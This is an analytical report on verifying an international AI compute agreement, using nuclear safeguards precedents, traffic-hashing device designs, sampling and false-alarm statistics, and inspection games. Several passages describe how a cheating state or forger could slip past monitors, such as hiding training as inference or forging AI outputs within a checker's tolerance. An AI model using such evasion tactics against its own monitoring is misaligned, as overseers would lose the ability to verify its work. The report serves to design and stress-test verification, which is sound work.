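*Managed access* is inspection under agreed limits that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same terms at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had narrower rules. Inspectors watched one production plant, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving it without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under such rules.

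The nuclear agreement with Iran left a larger gap. It required extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives needed for a bomb. Access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. Coe and Vaynman reply to critics of the gap that Iran might have found an agreement that opened the bases to monitoring too dangerous to accept.

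For AI, the more chips State A shields from inspection, the more assurance State B loses. Suppose State A keeps 10,000 of its 100,000 chips behind a screen for military work. Under the earlier assumptions, those chips could complete the forbidden training run from the previous section in 15 months. State B's limit of about 500 hidden chips therefore applies to screened chips as well, unless other evidence, such as power readings, can rule out training behind the screen.

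*Equipment that both sides examine* has a long history in nuclear arms control. Cankaya describes two devices for inspecting warheads without revealing their design. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom circuits for a single comparison. Such devices have to stay simple. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have not produced mutually trusted electronics beyond very minimal chips. Researchers have sabotaged circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Joint examination has another drawback for State B, because State A learns how to build accurate replicas.

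*Random choice between identical devices* makes sabotage riskier. State B delivers ten monitors, and State A picks one at random to install and takes the other nine apart. If State B has tampered with one monitor, there is a one-in-ten chance that State A installs it. If State B has tampered with two or more, at least one goes to the laboratory. The check in Aumann and Lindell's protocol works the same way, and both depend on the examiner being able to recognise a bad copy. If State B has altered all ten monitors in a way that the laboratory cannot detect, the random choice gives no protection. State B also has to guard the chosen monitor so that State A cannot alter it after the draw.

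*Outputs in an agreed format* limit what information can leave a device. A warhead detector may show only a green or a red light, and an AI audit may return only a pass or the hashes of suspicious records. Shorter outputs can carry less stolen data. But a red light gives State B little to investigate or show its allies as evidence, and a green light doesn't rule out kinds of violation that nobody anticipated when the states agreed on the format.

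Daley proposes that State A should be able to check what each channel collected, kept and disclosed, and calls this property *filterability*. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could achieve this against a hostile state. Without filterability, he expects a cycle in which State A restricts its data for fear of spying, State B becomes less certain, and State B then asks for more access. Better AI analysis could worsen this cycle by letting State B infer more from any data it gets. The same fear complicated the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, where inspections offered both reassurance and a chance to spy.

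### Two designs without a shared chip

Neither state will trust the other's chips, so both designs rely on optical parts that contain no computer. A *fibre splitter*, for instance, is made of fused glass strands that send the same light to two places, and both states can examine it under a microscope.

In the Oxford design by Cankaya and colleagues, the taps that hash a data centre's traffic protect State A in four steps:

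1. A device that State B trusts computes the hashes and sends them out through a fibre.
2. A splitter gives State A a copy of this signal. State A calculates the same hashes from its own records and checks that nothing else has left.
3. State A's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at times that it controls, which removes messages hidden in their timing or in the light itself.
4. A second splitter shows State B what State A's equipment sent, so State A cannot change the hashes without State B noticing.

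The design also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of network messages that could carry hidden data. Each state commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one state chose its number at random.

Cankaya's draft extends the method to the machines that examine State A's records. These machines stay inside State A's facility, and State B's requests arrive through a one-way link whose sending end has a laser but no receiver. At least three small clusters repeat the work: one that State A trusts, one that State B trusts and one that a third party trusts. A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. For the heavy calculations, each state can use fast chips that it doesn't trust, because a simpler device gives the chips their inputs, withholds State A's declared result from them and makes the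 comparison itself.

Under this arrangement, State A can block an incriminating result by having its own cluster return a different one. Cankaya proposes that any mismatch trigger an investigation, but he leaves the form of that investigation to be decided politically. The comparison also fails if all the clusters share the same flaw, so they need different hardware and mostly different software.

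Nobody has yet tested either design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point to existing network equipment that reaches such speeds, and expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

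State B would not yet have full assurance either, because a cheating State A could hide data in the small variations that also occur in honest AI outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making every calculation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

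Hashes hide the content of State A's traffic but not necessarily its volume. If the device sends one hash for every fixed amount of data, State B can see when the data centre is busy, which is the kind of pattern that worries Daley. The device could mask this pattern by sending meaningless hashes at quiet times, but State B would need a way to tell that they weren't hiding real traffic.

The examining machines are more sensitive still, because State B's own computer works there on State A's unencrypted secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. He thinks the machines might fit into three server racks, which would make them easier to guard than a whole data centre, but he has not settled how to install them, power them or feed them data safely. Giving every data centre its own set would leave State A with more places to guard, while sharing a set among several would mean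 sending its secrets between sites. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for State B's computer to handle the secrets.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers some support for the individual parts of Cankaya's proposal. It concludes that builders could already use one-way links and strict separation between systems to protect AI models from the most capable states. But the facilities it describes have limited connections and fixed software, whereas Cankaya wants State B to be able to run new analysis programs as the rules change. State A would have to examine each new program before giving it access to secrets.

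## Setting the violation size, warning time and error rates

With both threat models written down, State B can decide how good its checks have to be. A standard of soundness needs four numbers: the smallest violation that matters, the time allowed for finding it, the probability of finding it in that time, and the false-alarm rate that both states will tolerate. A 95% chance of detection is little use if it holds only for violations ten times larger than the smallest that matters, or if the alarm comes after State A has finished its model. Auditors make a similar choice when they decide how large an error in a company's accounts must be to matter.

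The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used numbers of this kind since the 1970s. It inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to bombs. Its standard agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection, but does not define "timely" or "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the IAEA asked a standing group of technical advisers to define them, and that the group submitted figures in 1977 after several years of work.

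### The nuclear precedent

A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one explosive device, including what it would lose in manufacturing. The advisers based timeliness on *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. They assumed the state already had every facility it needed, had rehearsed the process and had built all the other parts.

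The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA (2022) *Safeguards Glossary*. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition, which Cochran quotes.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
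| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In an early-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA said it wanted a detection probability of 90–95%. Its 2022 glossary recommends a very small false alarm probability, such as 1%, which inspectors set before they run a test.

In the earlier account, the IAEA acknowledged that nobody could deduce these numbers from physics and that they were partly a policy choice, and it called them provisional guidelines. At each plant, inspectors aimed for what their instruments and the plant's operator could manage. They could do better than the guideline at a power reactor because they counted fuel assemblies, each of which held at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. Plants that handle powders and liquids were harder because measurements there were uncertain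 by about 1% of the material.

Cochran describes a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, or 8 kg, inspectors can keep false alarms at 1% only by waiting to raise the alarm until about 19 kg seems to be missing. They would then notice the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) only 9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of noticing a loss, they would have to accept a violation size of 32 kg, or four significant quantities. The two states therefore cannot choose all four numbers freely, and must either accept what the instruments allow or pay for better ones.

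The IAEA made such concessions. At a few plants handling low enriched uranium, it set the inspection goal as high as five significant quantities, reasoning that a cheating state would still have to put the uranium through a reactor or an enrichment plant, where inspectors would have another chance to detect the diversion. A state could also take less than one significant quantity from each of many plants. The IAEA thought this would be unattractive because so many people would have to take part, and that inspections strict enough to rule it out would be politically unacceptable.

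### What critics objected to

The sharpest criticism of the violation size came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation. In *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran and Paine (1995) called the IAEA's significant quantities technically indefensible. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, and by 1951 the United States had tested designs that used far less. Cochran and Paine proposed cutting the significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They also argued that the limit should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state can collect material from several places.

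The IAEA had treated smaller bombs as special cases that required the sophisticated techniques of established nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine replied that much of the necessary knowledge had since become public. The two sides disagreed about how skilled a cheat the threat model should assume.

A stricter limit also costs more to enforce. Cochran and Paine imagine a fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and operators can measure it to within about 10%. With a limit of 8 kg, the uncertainty would become serious after about five years. With a limit of 1 kg, the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year. They suspected that the IAEA was reluctant to change because of small budgets and plants that couldn't meet a stricter standard.

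Cochran later argued that a timeliness goal of one month is too long, because a prepared state would need only 7–10 days to shape plutonium metal into weapon parts. He argued that it is also too short for diplomacy, because IAEA staff would hardly have time to report to their governing board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the state had finished. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

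Experts also disagree about what the goals are for. The advisers offered them as aids to planning, but the analyst Marvin Miller thought it reasonable to treat them as the test of whether safeguards work. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits his argument roughly fifteen years later and notes that the goals had not changed but were "no longer universally applied".

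The 2022 glossary keeps the old significant quantities but describes a more flexible way of using them. Its section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the goals of one month, three months and one year. Detection time is now an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a bomb. The IAEA makes a separate plan for each state, taking account of its nuclear industry and how well it cooperates. The plan sets targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Inspectors commonly choose sample sizes that give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of picking a falsified item, but the true detection probability may be lower if their instruments do not reveal the falsification. Separate plans let the IAEA concentrate its effort where it matters most, but they are internal, so a rival state cannot easily tell how much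 assurance it is getting.

### Why the numbers stop at the declared site

All these calculations start from a state's declaration. Inspectors use the declaration to establish how much material a plant should contain, and then work out how likely they are to notice that some is missing. They cannot do this for a secret plant, because the state has not declared it. After the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s, it began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, a distinction that Baker and colleagues applied to AI. If the IAEA has wider access and finds no indication to the contrary, it can now conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but this conclusion is a judgement without a detection probability.

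Listner, Canty and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* why inspectors had avoided putting a number on this judgement. A secret plant could be anywhere in the country, evidence of secret imports could be anywhere in the world, and nobody knows in advance which clue will matter. But without a number, the IAEA cannot explain why it spends a given share of its budget looking for secret plants. The paper suggests four ways to get such a number.

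The simplest way to estimate the detection probability for secret plants is by analogy with declared ones. If a full set of measures misses 10% of violations at declared plants, the analyst assumes that a full set against secret plants also misses 10%, and that half the measures give half the 90% detection probability, or 45%. Listner and colleagues admit that hardly anyone could validate these figures.

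A Bayesian method starts with the probability that a state is running, say, a secret reprocessing plant. Analysts update this probability with each piece of information and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. They then use a simulation to estimate how often they would miss a real plant. The starting probability is hard to choose because treating all states equally would mean giving each the same one, which Listner and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

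Analysts could instead use past cases and divide the number of violations that verification missed by the total number of violations. But there are few cases to count, and the result would be too low because it would leave out violations that nobody ever discovered.

The last method breaks intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. If stage $j$ misses a violation with probability $\beta_j$, and the stages fail independently, the whole process misses it with probability

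$$\beta = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{5} (1-\beta_j).$$

Five stages that each miss 10% would together miss 41%. This calculation helps show which stage to improve, but somebody still has to estimate the five probabilities. Listner and colleagues offer all four methods as starting points for discussion, and none would give State B a figure it could defend to a sceptical ally.

### Adequate and effective verification

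American arms controllers have generally described their verification standards in words, while the IAEA used numbers. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, the standard was "adequate" verification, which left open how much cheating could go undetected. *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the assumption that small secret violations didn't matter. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the SS-25, a new long-range missile.

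*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes the definition of "effective" verification that Paul Nitze, a former ambassador, gave at Senate hearings on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under his definition, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it early enough to respond effectively and deny the other side any benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

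Nitze's definition covers the size of the violation and the warning time, and ties both to how the United States could respond. It includes no detection probability and doesn't mention false alarms. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Nitze told senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles. But he expected that a hidden force large enough to matter would be costly and risky, and would become less reliable over time because the Soviet Union could not flight-test it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that former CIA director William Colby also thought the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

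In early 1990 East Germany announced it was scrapping its SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty had required the Soviet Union to eliminate by November 1989. The United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. The Soviet Union had not declared 72 of these missiles, and said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. It also judged that the treaty had strengthened Western security, because the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 other missiles.

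Whether verification had been "effective" depended on whether 72 missiles were militarily significant. The Senate required the president to compare the military significance of violations with that of compliance, but Hafemeister, who had worked on the requirement as a Senate staff member, found that the resulting report had only one sentence on the question for this treaty. With a verbal standard like this, a government can weigh circumstances that nobody foresaw, but it can also decide what counts as significant after it knows what happened. State B should therefore at least write down a violation size and a date beforehand.

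### A significant quantity of computation

By analogy, a significant quantity of computation would be the amount that might allow a state to train a forbidden model. Proposals differ widely on the figure. In a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, one draft agreement bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, another above $10^{25}$ and two more above $10^{27}$. If an H100 chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years.

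An agreement may need a lower limit for a state that starts from a finished model, just as the IAEA takes into account how close a material is to weapons use. The draft with the $10^{24}$ limit sets a lower limit of $10^{23}$ for further training of existing models.

Computation differs from plutonium in that it accumulates over time. Suppose that a forbidden run needs $Q$ chip-months, that a cheat has $H$ chips, and that a response takes $R$ months. State B then has to detect the run within

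$$t \le \frac{Q}{H} - R$$

months of its start. The forbidden run assumed earlier, with 50,000 chips working for three months, needs 150,000 chip-months, or about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the speed above. A cheat with 10,000 chips would need 15 months. If a response takes six months, State B has nine months to detect the run.

The threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for satellite searches is based on how recognisable a site's cooling equipment is, and is therefore not itself a significant quantity. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which are unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The figure comes from a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer, which tested software that recognises data centres in images. In the sample, the software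 found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state does try, nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

Smaller violations take more work to find, even when every chip is registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes a world with 2.5 billion chips and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if the violation used 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it used 10,000. For comparison, the paper estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 inventory items a year, besides checking seals.

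Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse, because better training methods achieve the same capability with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, but they give no rate. If the computation needed halved every year, the 150,000 chip-months would shrink to 18,750 after three years, and 10,000 chips could finish in under two months. The IAEA has kept its main significant quantities for more than four decades despite criticism, but an AI agreement would have to revise its limit within a few years unless it also slowed research into better methods. Faster chips also make the problem worse, because they fit the same computation into smaller buildings, so the agreement should state its limit in operations and convert it into chips at each review.

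**Response time** is the least studied of these quantities. State B has to confirm the alarm, consult allies, decide what to do and do it. At a declared site the last step could be quick, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips from one point, but the operator answers to State A. At a hidden site, State B may know that chips are missing but not where they are. State B also can't rely on the ban on flight tests that reassured Nitze, because State A could train and test a secret model in the same building.

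### An illustrative standard for State A

The standard below uses a violation size of 150,000 H100 chip-months. It allows one month for a response at declared sites and six months at hidden ones. None of these figures comes from a treaty, and negotiators could reasonably change any of them.

| What State A does | Time to finish the run | State B must detect it within | Required detection probability |
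|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely labels work on all 100,000 declared chips | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 90% |
| Uses the 12 million chip-hours a month that it reports as idle | 9 months | 8 months | 90% |
| Trains on 5,000 hidden chips | 30 months | 24 months | 90%, though nobody can yet verify this figure |

The standard allows at most a 5% chance per year, across all checks, that State B formally accuses a compliant State A. The IAEA's example of a 1% false alarm rate per test would not be strict enough. If State B tested ten sites every month at that rate and the errors were independent, it would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm a year. State B therefore needs a way to resolve most anomalies before it makes an accusation.

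The two-week limit in the first row is nearly as demanding as the conversion time for plutonium metal. It is this short because State A has so many chips in legal use, and better monitoring can't lengthen it. If State A openly expelled the inspectors, it could finish in the same six weeks, so State B might prefer to negotiate for fewer declared chips.

The third row is the weakest. If State B's analysts could defend only a 50% chance of finding the hidden chips, the system would be no better than that. A smaller hidden stock would be harder to find but would give State B more time. With 1,000 chips, State A would need more than 12 years. Algorithmic progress would shorten the time needed. If the computation needed halved every year, then after three years a new run on 5,000 hidden chips would take less than four months, which is shorter than the six months reserved for a response. To keep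 the original 30 months, State B would have to limit the hidden stock to about 625 chips.

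## Calculating sample sizes, false alarms and deterrence

The standard for State A requires a 90% chance of detection and allows a 5% chance per year of a false accusation. To meet it, State B must work out how many records to check and how large a mismatch should raise an alarm. It must also assess whether the resulting risk of exposure would stop State A from cheating.

### How many records to check

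Suppose that a share $f$ of State A's records is false, and that a check exposes a false record with probability $d$, the *power* of the check. One randomly chosen record then exposes the cheating with probability $fd$. If State B checks $n$ records and the results are independent, all of them miss with probability $(1-fd)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false record caught}) = 1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 1% of the records are false and a check always detects a false record, 300 checks give State B a 95% chance of catching at least one. If a check detects only one in ten false records ($d = 0.1$), that chance falls to 26%, and State B would need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

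If $n$ checks find nothing, State B can be 95% confident that $fd$ is below about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*). After 300 clean checks with a perfect test, it can rule out a false share above 1%. If $d = 0.1$, the same number of clean checks can only rule out a share above 10%.

The size of the violation determines $f$. The statistics volume of the IAEA's safeguards manual (1982) describes a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, where inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A cheat would have to empty 75 containers, and inspectors would need to check 470 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one.

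State A's forbidden run is a much larger share of its work. If it hid 150,000 chip-months in one year's records, 12.5% of the recorded work would be false, and 23 perfect checks would give State B a 95% chance of catching it. But State B has to sample in proportion to chip-hours. If it were equally likely to pick every file, State A could put the whole run into one enormous file among millions of small ones.

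State A could also spread the false records over several data centres. The IAEA's manual shows why this need not help. Suppose that State B samples each site heavily enough to have only a 5% chance of missing the whole violation there. If State A puts a share $s_k$ of the violation at site $k$, the chance of missing that part is about $0.05^{s_k}$. The shares add up to one, so the chance of missing every part is

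$$0.05^{s_1}\times 0.05^{s_2}\times\dots = 0.05.$$

None of this helps against work that State A leaves out of its log, because $f$ may then be zero.

The formula also assumes that each false record is equally and independently likely to be exposed, but a cheat will choose the falsification that the check is least likely to detect. Inspectors at the fuel plant might tip each sampled container to feel whether it is roughly as heavy as recorded. A cheat who expects this can take slightly less than half the uranium from each of about 150 containers instead of emptying 75. Inspectors therefore also have to measure some containers precisely, and the manual's formula puts that number at about 240.

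The cheat may respond by taking a tiny amount from every container. Measuring more containers averages out random errors, but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) tested the usual assumption that a cheat takes equal amounts from each item, and found that how well tests detect partly emptied items is more complicated than this assumption suggests.

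### What false alarms cost

If State B makes 300 checks a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will get about 11 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, it would need a rate of about 1 in 2 million per check. But the standard limits accusations rather than alarms, so State B can accept 11 false alarms a year if its follow-up clears all but about one in 200 of them.

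How seriously State B should take an alarm depends partly on how likely cheating was beforehand. *Bayes' rule* combines this prior probability $\pi$ with the detection probability $p$ and the false-alarm probability $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

Suppose State B thinks there is a 5% chance that State A will cheat in a given year, and that its verification system as a whole has a 95% chance of detecting cheating and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a year when State A complies. Over 1,000 years, State A would on average cheat in 50 and set off an alarm in 47.5 of them. It would comply in the other 950, and the system would raise a false alarm in 47.5 of those. An alarm therefore has only a 50% chance of indicating real cheating.

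Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise this figure to 83%. A second alarm, from a check with the original error rates, would raise it to 95%, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. Running the same flawed software again would add almost nothing.

Allies can also disagree about the same alarm. An official who put the chance of cheating at 50% before the alarm would now put it at 95%, while one who started at 1% would put it at 16%. If verification deters State A, the prior probability of cheating falls, and most of the remaining alarms will be false.

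### Where to set the threshold

Many checks produce a measurement instead of a yes or no, so someone has to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. At a nuclear plant, inspectors start with the material present at the beginning of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left. The result, the *material balance*, should be zero if nobody has taken anything, but measurement errors give it some spread $\sigma$. The alarm threshold is usually two to three times $\sigma$, according to Burr, Bonner and colleagues in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*.

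Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, give the chance of detecting a loss $M$ as

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma} - z_\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $z_\alpha$ is the threshold in units of $\sigma$. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at $1.65\sigma$. Inspectors then notice a loss of that size half the time, and a loss of $3.3\sigma$ 95% of the time.

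At the small plutonium plant described earlier, where $\sigma$ is 8 kg, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% would increase the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 9% to 26%. To reach 95% at the 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to reduce $\sigma$ to about 2.4 kg. Burr and colleagues say that large-throughput plants typically cannot achieve this over a whole year.

Inspectors also have to estimate $\sigma$ from past measurements, which makes the threshold uncertain. In one example from Burr and colleagues, inspectors have ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections. If they set the threshold at 1.65 times the estimated $\sigma$, there is only a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or less. To be 99% sure that it is, they would have to set the threshold at 2.94 times the estimated $\sigma$, and they would then miss more real losses.

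A cheat can exploit tests that treat each period separately by taking a little in each one. Suppose inspectors calculate a balance every month and set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm in a year is 5%. They then have a 76% chance of detecting a loss of $3.3\sigma$ that occurs in a single month, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of one month's balance. If the cheat takes a twelfth of that amount each month, the chance of detection falls to 11%. Testing the total for the year would raise that chance to 24%, assuming that the monthly errors are independent.

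Burr and colleagues also describe *Page's test*, which keeps a running total. Each period, inspectors add the latest balance, measured in units of $\sigma$, and subtract a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. A large allowance with a low alarm threshold works well for sudden losses, and a small allowance with a high threshold works well for slow ones, so inspectors can run both versions. But inspectors usually decide once a year, and a cheat who takes half the amount in each of two years is harder to catch.

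State A could use the same tactic with chip-hours. If State B tolerates a 5% gap in the monthly accounts, State A can secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips without exceeding the tolerance. To hold State A to the earlier limit of 500 chips, State B would have to cut the tolerance to 0.5%.

A cheat can also choose between falsifying records and leaving them accurate in the hope that measurement errors will hide the loss. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic assume that the cheat picks whichever strategy, or mixture of the two, gives inspectors the lowest chance of detection. They call this minimum the *guaranteed* probability of detection.

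In one IAEA manual example, set in a plant making plutonium fuel, inspectors were guaranteed only a 41% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, because the cheat's best strategy was to leave the records accurate. Checking more records could not have raised that minimum. Inspectors could even have let their chance of missing falsified records rise from 20% to 34% without lowering it.

### Re-running AI work with and without a tolerance

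Re-execution also needs a threshold if the same input can produce different outputs. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI Workflows* (Alimoğlu, 2026) studies a small chain of steps in which a language model answers questions. The operator commits to an answer, and a checker later puts the same question to the model several times. Software scores how much the committed answer differs in meaning from each new one, with 0 for identical text. The checker accepts the answer if the median score is within the threshold.

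Alimoğlu first set a fixed distance threshold of 0.608, which best separated honest repeats from answers to different questions in the calibration data. On new questions, the check accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones. But when the operator committed to a confident wrong answer to the right question, the check caught only 3 of 29 forgeries with one repeat and 2 of 29 with five repeats. One accepted forgery reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, and its distance from an accurate answer was 0.115.

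Repeating the question makes the estimate of the distance more precise but does not change the distance. If a forgery lies within the tolerance, more repeats only make the checker more certain to accept it. Repeats do not add to the $n$ above, which counts separate records. Checking more records still helps as long as each false one has some chance of being detected.

Changing the threshold helped more. Honest repeats were typically only 0.088 apart, so a threshold of 0.608 was far too loose for most questions. Alimoğlu then calculated a separate limit for each question, equal to the average distance between the repeated answers plus one standard deviation. With five repeats, this rule caught 19 of 29 forgeries and accepted all 15 honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 honest answers caught 9 forgeries.

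Alimoğlu also tested an attacker that knew the rule and used its own repeats to choose the most convincing forgery. The check still caught 11 of 15 forgeries, with a tighter limit that depended on answers the checker drew only after the attacker had committed. When the attacker could skip questions on which its own repeats clearly predicted failure, the check caught 6 of the remaining 10.

The new rule raises $d$ in the sampling formula from about 0.07 to 0.66. If 1% of records were false, 300 checks would then have an 86% chance of catching one instead of 19%, provided that real forgeries were no better than those in the test. The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. There were none in 15 honest trials, but by the rule of three that excludes only rates above about 20%. With three repeats instead of five, the new rule wrongly rejected 3 of the 15.

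Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the *batch size* (the number of requests the chip handles together). When Cankaya kept these conditions fixed, repeated runs on unmodified software matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines, used for compressed models, that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

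State A would have to record the chip type, the exact model weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each step. These details account only for rounding, so State A would also have to record any random numbers the software used to choose words.

State B would not need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors. In a test on one block of a small language model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three server processors based on the arithmetic alone, and probably at least ten times as many in practice.

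Exact matching can also expose cheating that a tolerance would hide. When Cankaya re-ran work on a different type of chip without imitating the original's rounding, the differences between the chips hid the effect of batch size. A verifier that tolerated those differences could therefore miss unreported requests that a state had added to a batch. Exact matching usually reveals such additions, but some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical outputs, and batch size also had no visible effect when the model read long inputs.

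The imitation program does not yet cover the more complicated designs of most frontier models, although repeated runs of several such models matched each other. It also failed on one operation for very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's software used a proprietary routine and 38% of the values differed. The experiments covered only inference. Training uses more routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can choose repeatable ones.

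Even so, exact inference checks would help State B. State A could not safely record a training run as inference unless it also computed the answers it claimed to have produced, and that would use some of the chip-hours it wanted to hide.

### How much detection is enough to deter

Suppose that State A gains $g$ if it cheats successfully and loses $c$ if State B exposes it, both compared with complying. With a probability of exposure $p$, cheating brings State A an average of $(1-p)g - pc$. This is negative, and State A does better to comply, when

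$$p > \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

The table shows how many checks State B would need if 1% of the records were false and its check never missed a false one.

| Value of the prize | Detection probability must exceed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the cost of exposure | 10% | 11 |
| Equal to the cost of exposure | 50% | 69 |
| 99 times the cost of exposure | 99% | 459 |

If State A can cheat only by falsifying records, State B can deter it with a few hundred checks, even when the prize is very large. If State A can use hidden chips instead, and State B has a 50% chance of finding them, State A is deterred only if it would lose more from exposure than the prize is worth.

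The condition also assumes that State A loses the prize if it is caught. If State B detects the run too late to prevent State A from keeping the prize, cheating brings State A $g - pc$ on average, and State B needs $p > g/c$ to deter cheating. When the value of the prize, $g$, is at least as large as the loss from exposure, $c$, even certain detection would not deter State A.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well. If a compliant State A faces the same punishment with probability $\alpha$, the requirement becomes

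$$p > \frac{g+\alpha c}{g+c}.$$

For the smallest prize in the table, a 5% chance of false punishment raises the required detection probability from 10% to 14.5%, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to do so.

### Why inspections should be random and announced

State A will look for times and places where $p$ is low. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the branch of game theory that deals with this problem, which began in the 1960s with arms control. Unlike an ordinary statistical test, an inspection game allows for an opponent who may have manipulated the data, and the inspector has to use limited resources strategically.

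Suppose State B can inspect one of two data centres each month. If it alternates between them, State A can always cheat at the one that isn't due for inspection. If State B tosses a coin, State A faces a 50% chance of inspection wherever it cheats. Any other odds would leave one site with less than a 50% chance, and State A would cheat there.

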